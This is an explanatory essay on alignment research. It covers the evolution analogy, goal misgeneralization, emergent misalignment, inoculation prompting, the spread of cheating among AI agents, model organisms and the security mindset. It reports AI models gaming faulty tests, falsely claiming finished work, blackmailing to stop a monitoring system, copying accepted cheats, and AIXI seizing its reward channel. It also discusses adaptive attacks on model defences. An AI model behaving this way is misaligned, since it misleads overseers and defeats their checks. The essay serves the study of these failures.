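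He said this in advance, which helps, but he didn't specify the thresholds. AI models have become far more capable since then, and developers still steer them with related methods, with imperfect results. So far there has been no single jump in ability at which all those methods stopped working. This is some evidence against an early left turn, but very little against one at a level of ability that no system has reached. Direct evidence is now a better guide to present systems than evolution is. For much more capable systems, both kinds of evidence require extrapolation, though the extrapolation from existing models is shorter.

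### The six questions applied to evolution

The weak and strong conclusions give different answers to nearly every question:

| Question | Training for X need not produce a system that wants X | AI will probably want something else and make a sharp left turn |
|---|---|---|
| What is the conclusion? | a possibility | a high probability and a claim about timing |
| Is the source true? | yes, since people knowingly limit their families | partly, since the leap happened but its cause is disputed |
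| What is the mechanism? | several sets of desires led to the same success | the accumulation of culture, or something more general |
| Does AI have what it needs? | yes, because different motives can earn the same reward | uncertain, because developers supervise training but models can build on one another's work |
| Do rivals point elsewhere? | no, as one example is enough | yes, breeding and lifetime learning give milder or conditional forecasts |
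| Is there direct evidence? | yes, so the analogy is no longer needed | only for systems up to the present level |

Evolution supports the weak conclusion, so a developer is mistaken to assume that a model must want whatever its training rewarded. It doesn't support the strong conclusion well enough, and anyone who holds that conclusion needs other grounds, such as Soares's argument that nothing pulls a system towards the right goals as strongly as training pulls it towards competence.

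Pope proposed a way to test part of the disagreement. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and predicted that no advance would ruin any of the techniques. He made an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure, which might need rebuilding for a new design. He suggested picking a technique and an advance at random, applying both to the same model, and measuring whether the technique still works. If advances made by AIs doing research began to break techniques that had survived advances made by people, Soares's prediction would look much stronger.

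## Experiments on trained models: inoculation, contagion and model organisms

People who argue by analogy take a causal relation from a familiar case and assume that it also holds for AI. Experiments on trained models can test whether it does. Researchers train copies of a network identically except for one thing, such as where a reward appears or how they word an instruction, and compare what the copies do. Because training is partly random, careful researchers repeat it several times.

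### Training for one thing and getting another

If the comparison with evolution holds, a system trained for X may pursue something that only accompanied X during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) tested this on small networks that played video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to go right.

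Counting coins alone could have hidden the failure, because an agent that runs through a level touches many coins by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is closer to the human case. The agent needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless. The researchers compared such habits to people's desire for food and love.

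These failures were easy to reduce. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere.

But developers have to know which feature to vary. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, the agent could have earned the reward by following either colour or shape, and the researchers had to run the test to find out which one it would follow.

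### Cheating that spreads into other behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave harmful advice, lied and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall that 20% of the model's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, and 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

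The original experiment included two controls. Models trained on secure code behaved normally. Other models were trained on the same insecure code as in the main experiment, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. These models also behaved normally, at least on the standard questions. Because the insecure code was identical, it can't explain why they behaved differently from the models in the main experiment. The difference seems to come from what writing the code implies about the writer.

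Rewarding a model can have the same effect without any examples of bad code. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and hinted at ways to cheat. Earning a reward this way, by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success, is called reward hacking. Some of the trained models learned to cheat, and after 24 training steps they did so almost every time. Their average misalignment score also rose on a set of tests that included chances to blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system and to frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

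Reward hacking also appears when researchers don't deliberately induce it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the model, when asked to repair software, sometimes looked up the published fix instead of working one out. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

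These experiments confirm the weak conclusion that people draw from evolution, but they also show that a model can learn bad behaviour that training never rewarded, which the comparison didn't predict. The CoinRun agent went right because going right had always led to the coin, whereas Llama was never rewarded for blackmail. A likely explanation is that language models learn from human writing, where people who cheat in one way often do other bad things, so training a model to cheat moves it towards a whole type of character. This explanation has no counterpart in evolution, since natural selection doesn't involve learning from human writing.

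The experiments are much weaker evidence about severity. In the blackmail test, the researchers supply both the motive and the compromising information, which could make the model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. Other tests could make a model look safer than it is. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, the figure was 25%. A rate from such a test applies to the situation tested, and nobody yet knows how often real users create situations that lead to misaligned behavior.

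### Inoculation prompting

If a model misbehaves because of what its training implies about it, changing that implication might help. In October 2025 two teams published a way to do this, which they called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction during training that openly requests the unwanted behaviour, then remove it before people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed the idea with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, which normally teaches the model both habits. When the training text included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. This largely prevented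 the misalignment in all three cases, but the models trained on insecure code still learned to write it.

A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose that the chance of some behaviour depends on a general tendency, *g*, and on the effect of whatever instruction is present, *c*:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(*g* + *c*))

Each training example of the behaviour raises both *g* and *c* by an amount proportional to 1 − chance, so an example that the model already expected changes it very little. Suppose that the chance is 1% at first without an instruction, and that training continues until it reaches 90%:

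| Instruction during training | Chance when training starts | Rise in *g* | Chance afterwards, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 6.8 | 90% |
| an irrelevant one | 1% | 3.4 | 23% |
| one that already produces the behaviour 90% of the time | 90% | 0 | 1% |

The last row illustrates the explanation Tan and colleagues favour: the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. The middle row shows a different effect, in which the model partly ties the behaviour to the instruction, even when the instruction is irrelevant. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven setups and concluded that researchers can mistake the second effect for the first.

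Both effects seem to be real, but the meaning of the instruction matters. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with insecure code, an instruction worded much like a successful one, but with no mention of bad code, gave no protection. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, measured how strongly different instructions produced an unwanted behaviour before training and how well they prevented the model from learning it. The two measures had correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the instructions produced the behaviour before training, so the team had no way to predict which would protect the model.

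*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, a larger reduction than irrelevant instructions achieved. Anthropic found that inoculation reduced misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and began using the method in training. But Jose and Stastny mention another team that repeated the reward hacking experiment on different models and found no measurable benefit. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that the method rarely taught models to give the right answer once they had stopped agreeing with a user's false claim.

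The behaviour can also come back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, with and without the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models their names and put general questions to them:

| | Trained without the instruction | Trained with it, tested without it | Trained and tested with it |
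|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is Hitler | 31% | at most 1% in seven of ten models | nearly 100% |
| Gives misaligned answers | 11% | 6% | 13% |

Some of the models also said they were Hitler when told to be funny while roleplaying, or even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. This is hard to test for because a developer would have to guess which harmless phrases bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers some help by showing that the phrases that revive a behaviour most strongly tend to produce activity inside the network similar to that produced by the original instruction. This similarity predicts how strongly a phrase revives the behaviour better than similarity in wording does.

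The problem is smaller when training is closer to what AI companies do. When GPT-4.1 learned from false answers it had written itself, restoring the instruction made 11.6% of its answers misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the share of misaligned answers to 3.1%. The subtitle of the first version of *Inoculation Prompting* described the method as able to "suppress" traits. Tan and colleagues later changed this to "reduce trait expression" for the conference version.

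#### Does it work like a vaccine?

A vaccine exposes the body to a harmless form or part of a germ, so that the immune system learns to recognise it and keeps cells that can respond quickly to the real one. Inoculation prompting has no counterpart to these cells. The developer adds an instruction during the harmful training, not before it, and the model learns less from that training because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour. An inoculated model may also behave worse when it is given the instruction again, whereas a vaccinated person should cope better with the germ. The medical comparison could therefore lead people to expect protection in the situation where developers most need to check for bad behaviour.

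Jose and Stastny tried something much closer to vaccination. Before any training that rewarded cheating, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. They intended it to then learn to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways, but it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Inoculation prompts in the same setup prevented the wider misalignment.

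The experiment used one model and a handful of runs, so it doesn't show that advance protection is impossible. Jose and Stastny did succeed in using the documents to link cheating to particular ethical opinions previously unconnected to it, and they suggest that creating a new association is easier than overriding an old one.

A version of the method that needs no instruction supports the idea that prevention works by taking pressure off the model. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a small set of extra parameters to produce the unwanted trait. They attach these to the model, freeze them, train a second set on data that contains both wanted and unwanted traits, and then discard the first set. Across nine setups this generally suppressed the unwanted trait, including hate speech that no instruction could get from the model, and the simplest version left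 fewer unexpected triggers. The results varied too much to say how large the improvement over other methods is. The extra parameters work more like a leg brace, which takes the load so that the muscles underneath don't develop, than like a vaccine.

At least one of the two original teams did not get the idea for its experiment from the biological name. Wichers and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that Daniel Tan proposed the name after they discovered that both teams were testing the same idea. Their own starting theory was that a model that cheated would still be learning to obey if the instructions asked for whatever the reward encouraged. A member of the project later wrote, in the discussion under *Inoculation prompting*, that the method probably doesn't work for that reason either. The team therefore seems to have found a useful technique through a mistaken theory. Neither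 the theory nor the name affects the measurements, but the name could mislead someone who is deciding where to use the technique.

### Contagion among AI agents

Companies increasingly use groups of AI agents that read and build on one another's work, so one agent's bad behavior might spread to the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to report any task it couldn't complete.

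For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. On one of the two problems, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

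The standard model of an epidemic divides a population of *N* people into those who can still catch the disease (*S*), those who are infected (*I*), and those who have recovered and are immune:

new infections per day = β × *S* × *I* / *N*

recoveries per day = γ × *I*

β measures how easily the disease spreads and γ how quickly people recover. When nearly everyone is susceptible, each case causes about β/γ others, so an outbreak grows if that ratio is above 1. With a β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.25, each case causes two more.

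The importance of contact carries over from epidemics to AI agents. Agents copy what they can see, so who sees whose work affects how far cheating can spread. As an epidemic model would predict, cheating reached more agents when Vaid linked them at random (34%) than when their neighbours were also one another's neighbours (26%), although the experiment was too small to be sure of this difference.

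Contact doesn't explain all the cheating, though. Each network had 191 agents besides the planted ones. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of that number, yet 11% cheated in the first round. Most of these cheaters probably had no cheating neighbour to copy.

A smaller experiment suggests why. In teams of seven, no agent cheated when it saw nothing from its teammates, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. An immune neighbour in an epidemic model can only protect you, but honest teammates here could make an agent more likely to cheat, apparently because their failures showed that honest work would not pass.

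The comparison between 44% and 2% also sorts agents by what their neighbours happened to do, so it may partly reflect other things that neighbours had in common. The problem clearly mattered, since all 3,055 agents who worked on the second one followed the rule. The better evidence for copying comes from experiments in which Vaid chose what each agent saw. This table gives the share of agents who cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in their team's record:

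| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The figures for gpt-5.6-terra don't fit a model in which each cheat is a separate chance of infection. One cheat cut the share of agents who stayed honest roughly in half, from 83% to 42%. Three independent exposures should have halved it three times, leaving about 11% honest and 89% cheating, but only 68% cheated. One example may already provide most of what an agent can learn from such a record, namely how to cheat and that somebody got away with it.

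Approval also changes how readily a cheat spreads. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Rejection helped, but many agents still cheated. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings worked better when they came early. In teams with one cheater whose work had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one honest agent had warned them, and 2 after two had. Once a cheat was recorded as accepted, most agents cheated despite a warning.

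Vaid compares the agents to people who break a rule after seeing others break it and get away with it. That fits the effect of the labels better than the comparison with a virus, which spreads whether or not anyone approves of it. It also suggests different remedies, such as withholding approval until code has passed hidden tests. Unlike people, though, these agents don't carry the habit with them. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32%), but most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The model's parameters hadn't changed, so the influence lasted only while the text carrying it was in the agent's context.

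Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that another team had found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. An estimate of β for one group of agents would therefore be of little use for predicting β in another.

### Model organisms

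Biologists use mice to study human diseases, and call a species used in this way a model organism. AI researchers have borrowed the term for a model that they deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden bias, to study that flaw. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that when misalignment arises on its own, researchers often don't know exactly what is wrong with the model and can't easily hold everything else constant. If they have planted the flaw themselves, they know what a good detection method should find.

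Results from mice sometimes apply to humans because the two species inherited most of their genes from common ancestors. Biologists can also check the particular mechanism, as they did for spinal muscular atrophy. Many treatments that work in mice still fail in people.

An AI model organism usually begins as an exact copy of an ordinary model, so the two are more closely related than a mouse and a human. The comparison with biology is weaker for the flaw being studied, because AI researchers often train the symptom directly, by showing the model thousands of examples of the behaviour they want. The researchers who studied spinal muscular atrophy reproduced its genetic cause in mice and let the symptoms develop. A flaw that develops by accident during ordinary training might be represented differently in the network and be easier or harder to find than one trained in deliberately.

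Researchers reach different conclusions depending on how they plant the same flaw in a model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) states in its subtitle that what researchers learn about a model's inner workings "strongly depends on training methodology". In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of that paper's models, which had harmless quirks. Two of them each displayed a quirk 71% of the time, but one chatted normally while the other kept repeating itself.

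Wang and colleagues also tested the logit lens, a tool that translates activity in a network's middle layers into words. It revealed the quirk more readily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). A researcher who tested the tool on a damaged model could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

They propose that a good model organism should reliably show the flaw, keep its other abilities, and write and process text much as the original model does. All eleven earlier projects they reviewed had measured how often the flaw appeared, but none had fully measured the model's ability to hold a conversation. To repair damaged models, they suggest mixing the flawed network with the original:

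new parameters = (1 − *q*) × original parameters + *q* × flawed parameters

A *q* of 1 keeps the whole flaw and all the damage, while a *q* of 0 restores the original. Researchers look for a value in between that keeps most of the flaw and little of the damage.

This is a good answer to the complaint that model organisms are broken in irrelevant ways. It doesn't answer the deeper complaint that their flaws may be unlike any that would arise naturally, because all three requirements only compare the organism with a healthy model.

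Researchers can reduce that worry by reproducing the cause instead of the symptom. Jose and Stastny came closer to this by rewarding Llama for passing faulty tests and letting the wider misalignment develop by itself, although they still had to hint at how to cheat. They also showed that the cause matters, because models that learned to cheat with an inoculation prompt cheated similarly to models that learned without one, but differed from them in their other behaviour.

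Repeating an experiment under varied conditions also helps. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on psychological research with language models, recommends checking whether a finding holds across different prompt wordings, tasks, model families and versions of the same model. Inoculation prompting has passed some of these checks and failed others. But a finding that holds for every current model may still not hold for a much more capable one, which might, for example, recognise that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute count model organisms among the indirect measures that researchers must use because they can't safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. They argue that people have no reliable way to judge how relevant such a measure is.

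Researchers could test that judgement. When developers find a flaw that arose by accident, they could keep that version of the model and let outside researchers try the detection methods that worked on planted flaws. If the methods usually failed, researchers would know not to trust planted flaws as stand-ins for accidental ones. A long run of successes would be evidence similar to the thousand sea trials against which naval engineers checked their model ships.

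## Adversarial tests: the comparison with computer security

Researchers who test a model usually choose the test situations, and the results are a good guide to how it will behave later if later situations are similar. People who defend computers can't count on that similarity, because an attacker looks for a situation the designers never tried, then uses it again and again. Yudkowsky and others argue that developers of advanced AI should meet the standard that such attackers make necessary in computer security.

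### The security mindset

The security mindset is the habit of assuming that an intelligent opponent will find any weakness a design leaves. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier illustrates it with a toy ant farm that came without ants. Buyers wrote their address on a card, and the company posted them a tube of live ants. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address written on the card.

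In Schneier's view, good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader made the more useful distinction that an engineer asks what a flood would do to the soil under a building, while a security professional asks what somebody could do to the building on purpose. *Security is Mathematics*, a reply from the same year, argued that the mindset is not unique to security, because universities have for centuries taught mathematicians to question hidden assumptions. Neither objection refutes the distinction between accident and attack, which concerns the cause of a failure rather than the talents of the person trying to prevent it.

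Yudkowsky developed Schneier's idea in two dialogues. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a security professional called Coral explains to a philanthropist called Amber that many programmers can manage "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining an attack and blocking it. If they fear that a thief will read the file of users' passwords, they encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. If that seems too weak, they can encrypt the key too and hide seven keys in seven places.

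Suppose a thief has a one in ten chance of finding each of seven keys. If the chances were independent, the thief would find all seven one time in ten million. But if a single flaw lets the thief read the whole disk, it exposes every key at once, and the chance of finding all seven is still about one in ten.

Coral's solution is to store only a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to calculate and very hard to reverse. When somebody logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file gets nothing that will work as a password. The system therefore no longer needs the assumption that nobody can read the file, which the first approach tries to defend.

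The dialogue also recounts a real case in which companies sent emails from false addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that any replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, which included bank statements and details about military bases in Iraq. A clever person might have foreseen this, but Coral would rather have a design that is safe even if nobody foresees the danger.

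### Why average reliability says little

An attacker can study or probe a defence after its designers have finished it, and needs to find only one weak point. A combination lock shows how much this matters. If it has six wheels with ten digits each, one combination in a million opens it. Someone who tests the lock with random combinations will probably see nothing wrong:

chance of seeing no failure = (1 − 0.000001)^(number of tests)

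| Random tests | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 5% |

Now suppose that each wheel clicks faintly when it reaches the right digit. A burglar who listens can work through the wheels one at a time and open the lock after trying at most 60 positions. Someone who has seen the maker's records can open it on the first attempt, every time. The failure rate of one in a million depended both on the lock and on the tester choosing combinations at random.

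When the number of possible inputs is large, more random testing can't reliably find the rare failures that an attacker could find. MIRI's example is a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds to find the first failure, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon.

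Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, from a reference site where Yudkowsky wrote about alignment, expresses the difference in terms borrowed from logic:

- **Bridge building:** find a design that stands up.
- **Security:** find a design such that every possible attack on it fails.

Bridges have to survive every load that crosses them, but a bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will normally hold a 30-tonne one. Engineers can therefore test the heaviest load and infer the rest. Inputs to a program have no such order, so a program may handle a thousand long messages correctly and fail on a short one.

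Extra complexity can even help the attacker. The makers of Enigma, the German cipher machine, added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This scrambled letters more thoroughly, but it also meant the machine could never turn a letter into itself. Codebreakers who guessed that a message contained a certain phrase could slide the phrase along the coded text and rule out every position where a letter of the phrase lined up with the same letter in the code. For a 20-letter phrase and random text, this excludes 1 − (25/26)²⁰, or about 54%, of the positions.

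### From attackers to optimisers

When Amber concludes that security is hard because the adversary may be cleverer than the programmer, Coral answers that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. An optimiser is any process that searches many possibilities for those that score best on some measure. High-scoring possibilities are often unusual, so a powerful optimiser tends to find whatever case a design overlooked, even if harm is not its goal. In the second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral suggests that any complex system under strong optimisation pressure may need the same care as a secure operating system.

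Arbital gives an example with no attacker in it. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI rewarded for compressing its observations would do science and make art, because finding patterns makes data easier to compress. A more thorough search would find that the AI could earn more reward by building machines that encrypt long strings of zeros and later reveal the key. The data would look random at first and then compress to almost nothing. Because the reward depends only on compression, and not on science or art, this would earn far more than any amount of physics.

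Yudkowsky concludes from this that if fast enough improvement would make an AI system hurt people, designers should build a system that is safe at any speed of improvement rather than spend their time estimating how quickly it will improve.

In the second dialogue, Coral also puts the odds against a careless project succeeding at a million to one, and says that good advice might make them 200,000 to one. Such advice multiplies the chance of success by five but only raises it from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, multiplying its odds by five would have brought it to 47%. The arithmetic is right, but the dispute is about AI developers' initial chance of success, and the dialogue simply supplies a number for an imaginary drone company.

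Critics of the dialogue point to PayPal, whose founders hadn't foreseen that fraud would be a serious problem and which succeeded largely because it learned to fight it. This is a good counterexample to the claim that a project has no hope unless it begins with the right mindset. But PayPal survived its early losses, so it doesn't show whether a project that can't survive any could succeed the same way.

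Another question is how seriously to take odd failures that do no damage. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat any bug that could crash it as a critical flaw, because a crash proves that the code doesn't behave as they believed. Browser makers likewise presume that attackers could exploit some kinds of crash. They have good evidence for this, since attackers have used a great many similar crashes to take over computers. Security researchers also usually expect anyone who reports a particular flaw to demonstrate it.

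Alignment researchers have a much shorter record to draw on. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the models that learned to cheat on faulty coding tests also became more misaligned in other ways. A few such cases justify investigating odd behaviour, but they can't show how often it leads to anything serious. To claim that a system is safe, a developer needs evidence beyond the lack of a demonstrated flaw.

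### When people attack a model

The comparison with computer security applies well to people who try to make a model do something its developers have forbidden. They can see the model's answers, try again as often as they like, and tell others what worked. Pope rejects most of the comparison but accepts it in this case. He wrote in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that ChatGPT behaved as OpenAI intended in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever user.

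There is also direct evidence from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which found that most of the published defences it tested failed against attackers who adapted to them. Developers therefore learn little from how often a model handles ordinary requests properly or resists last year's attacks. They need to know what a skilled person can achieve after studying the current defences.

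A defence that somebody can beat may still be worth having. Few burglars will spend a week on a lock if the house next door is open, and a defence that makes an attack take a month instead of a minute will stop most people. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one successful attacker could do. The worst case matters much more if the model's output could help somebody make a weapon than if it could only be offensive.

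### When nobody is attacking

Pope's main objection is about the other part of alignment, training an AI to have good values. He argues that usually no intelligence is looking for flaws in the training method. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. By contrast, a method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution, because gradient descent doesn't respond to a success by making the next attempt harder.

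Pope is right that gradient descent is not an opponent, but a search can find flaws without being hostile. Gradient descent moves towards whatever earns more reward, so it will reinforce cheating if cheating earns more reward and the model sometimes stumbles on it. Unlike an attacker, who looks for any useful weakness, it has no tendency to find flaws that don't affect the reward.

Developers also search when they choose which models to keep. Suppose 90% of training runs produce a model with a hidden flaw, and a test catches 99% of the flawed models and passes all the sound ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 900 models are flawed and 9 of those pass, along with the 100 sound ones. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes therefore has about an 8% chance (9 in 109) of ending up with a flawed one, although the test misses only 1% of flawed models.

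Finally, a trained model may itself search for ways to achieve its goals. Arbital's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that chooses its actions to maximise a number it receives through a reward channel. Hutter imagined that AIXI's programmers would teach it to behave by controlling the channel. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get a higher number by seizing the channel from them.

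| What does the searching | What it looks for | Does it adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| a person attacking a model | anything the defence overlooked | yes |
| gradient descent | settings that earn more reward | only if the defence affects the reward |
| developers choosing a model | a model that passes their tests | not on purpose, but flaws the tests miss survive |
| a model with conflicting aims | ways to achieve those aims | yes, if it is capable enough |

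Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but argues that it doesn't exist yet while developers are deciding how to train it, so it can't sabotage their work. He thinks they should aim for methods that don't create hostile intelligences, because no method could withstand every possible one. Arbital shares this aim and says that an AI should not be an adversary "if everything goes right". It recommends the security mindset as a way to achieve this, since designers have to ask whether an AI could satisfy its goal in some way they would hate.

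The two positions differ mainly over how many of the ways to train a capable AI would produce a hostile one. If most would, choosing a safe way requires the kind of scrutiny that cryptographers give to a cipher, but if few would, ordinary care may be enough. The analogy with security can't settle this because it takes for granted that an opponent already exists.

The implications of Pope's 99% figure also depend on what it measures. If 99% of training runs turn out well, a company that trains 100 models independently has only a 37% chance of getting no bad ones. That could be acceptable if one bad model does limited damage. If instead each model behaves well in 99% of situations, the result depends on whether anything steers it into the other 1%.

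Pope argues that any moral person would also act badly after enough pain, hunger or exhaustion, yet nobody concludes that all people are untrustworthy. Their trustworthiness depends on whether they seek out such situations or avoid them. Applying this test to an AI reveals more about its values than asking whether any input at all can make it misbehave. The test is also harder to pass than it may appear, because an AI that avoids bad situations when left alone can still meet users who are trying to create them.

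### Crude changes to a network

Pope also argues that machine learning is too unlike computer security for intuitions about one to help with the other. A neural network often keeps working after two neighbouring layers are swapped, as some critics of the rocket comparison have noted. Researchers can also add together the parameter changes from training on several tasks to get a network that is good at all of them. They can join parts of two different networks without further training, or double a network's size and usually get a better one.

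Secure systems can fail when their steps are reordered. For example, programmers add a random string called a salt to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password have different hashes. If they add the salt after hashing instead, the salt is nearly useless.

Critics reply that Pope's examples are about capabilities, whereas the analogy was about alignment. If a network still writes good code after somebody swaps its layers, that doesn't show it has kept whatever made it honest. The reply is fair. The examples also show only that networks tolerate changes made without regard to their weaknesses, and a system can do that while being very sensitive to changes chosen to exploit them.

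A toy image classifier has both properties. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by either +1 or −1, adds up the results, and labels the picture a cat if the total is above zero. Suppose that a picture scores 50. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect on the total is:

0.01 × √10,000 = 1

If somebody chooses each direction to lower the score, nothing cancels:

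0.01 × 10,000 = 100

The total falls to −50 and the label changes, although no pixel's value has shifted more than before. Real networks are more complicated, but researchers have known since 2013 that image classifiers can cope with random noise and still fail on tiny changes chosen to fool them.

Pope's examples do count against a stronger version of the analogy, in which an AI, like a cipher, fails unless every detail is exactly right. To test whether good behaviour survives crude changes as well as skill does, researchers would have to make the same changes and measure honesty or obedience instead. The experiments with insecure code suggest that the answer depends on the change, since training on a narrow task affected behaviour widely.

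### Whether anyone can make software secure

Some writers use the state of software security to forecast how alignment will go. *Security Mindset*, a post by someone who has attacked and defended software professionally since 2000, argues that after decades of experience "we still cannot produce secure software". Its author doubts that more than a few substantial programs could survive a year with a million-dollar bounty for breaking them, and thinks that alignment is far harder than software security.

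Events in 2026 support this description of the software people use. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Many of these flaws presumably existed already but had been harder to find. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploited seems to have doubled too, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400.

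Repairs have been slower. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026). Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix, though some of the rest may have been reported recently. Large companies can move faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026).

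Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "computer security"*, expects AI to find flaws in finished products without access to the source code. He is particularly worried about internet-connected cars, refrigerators and industrial equipment, because their software tends to be poor or old.

#### Difficulty or neglect

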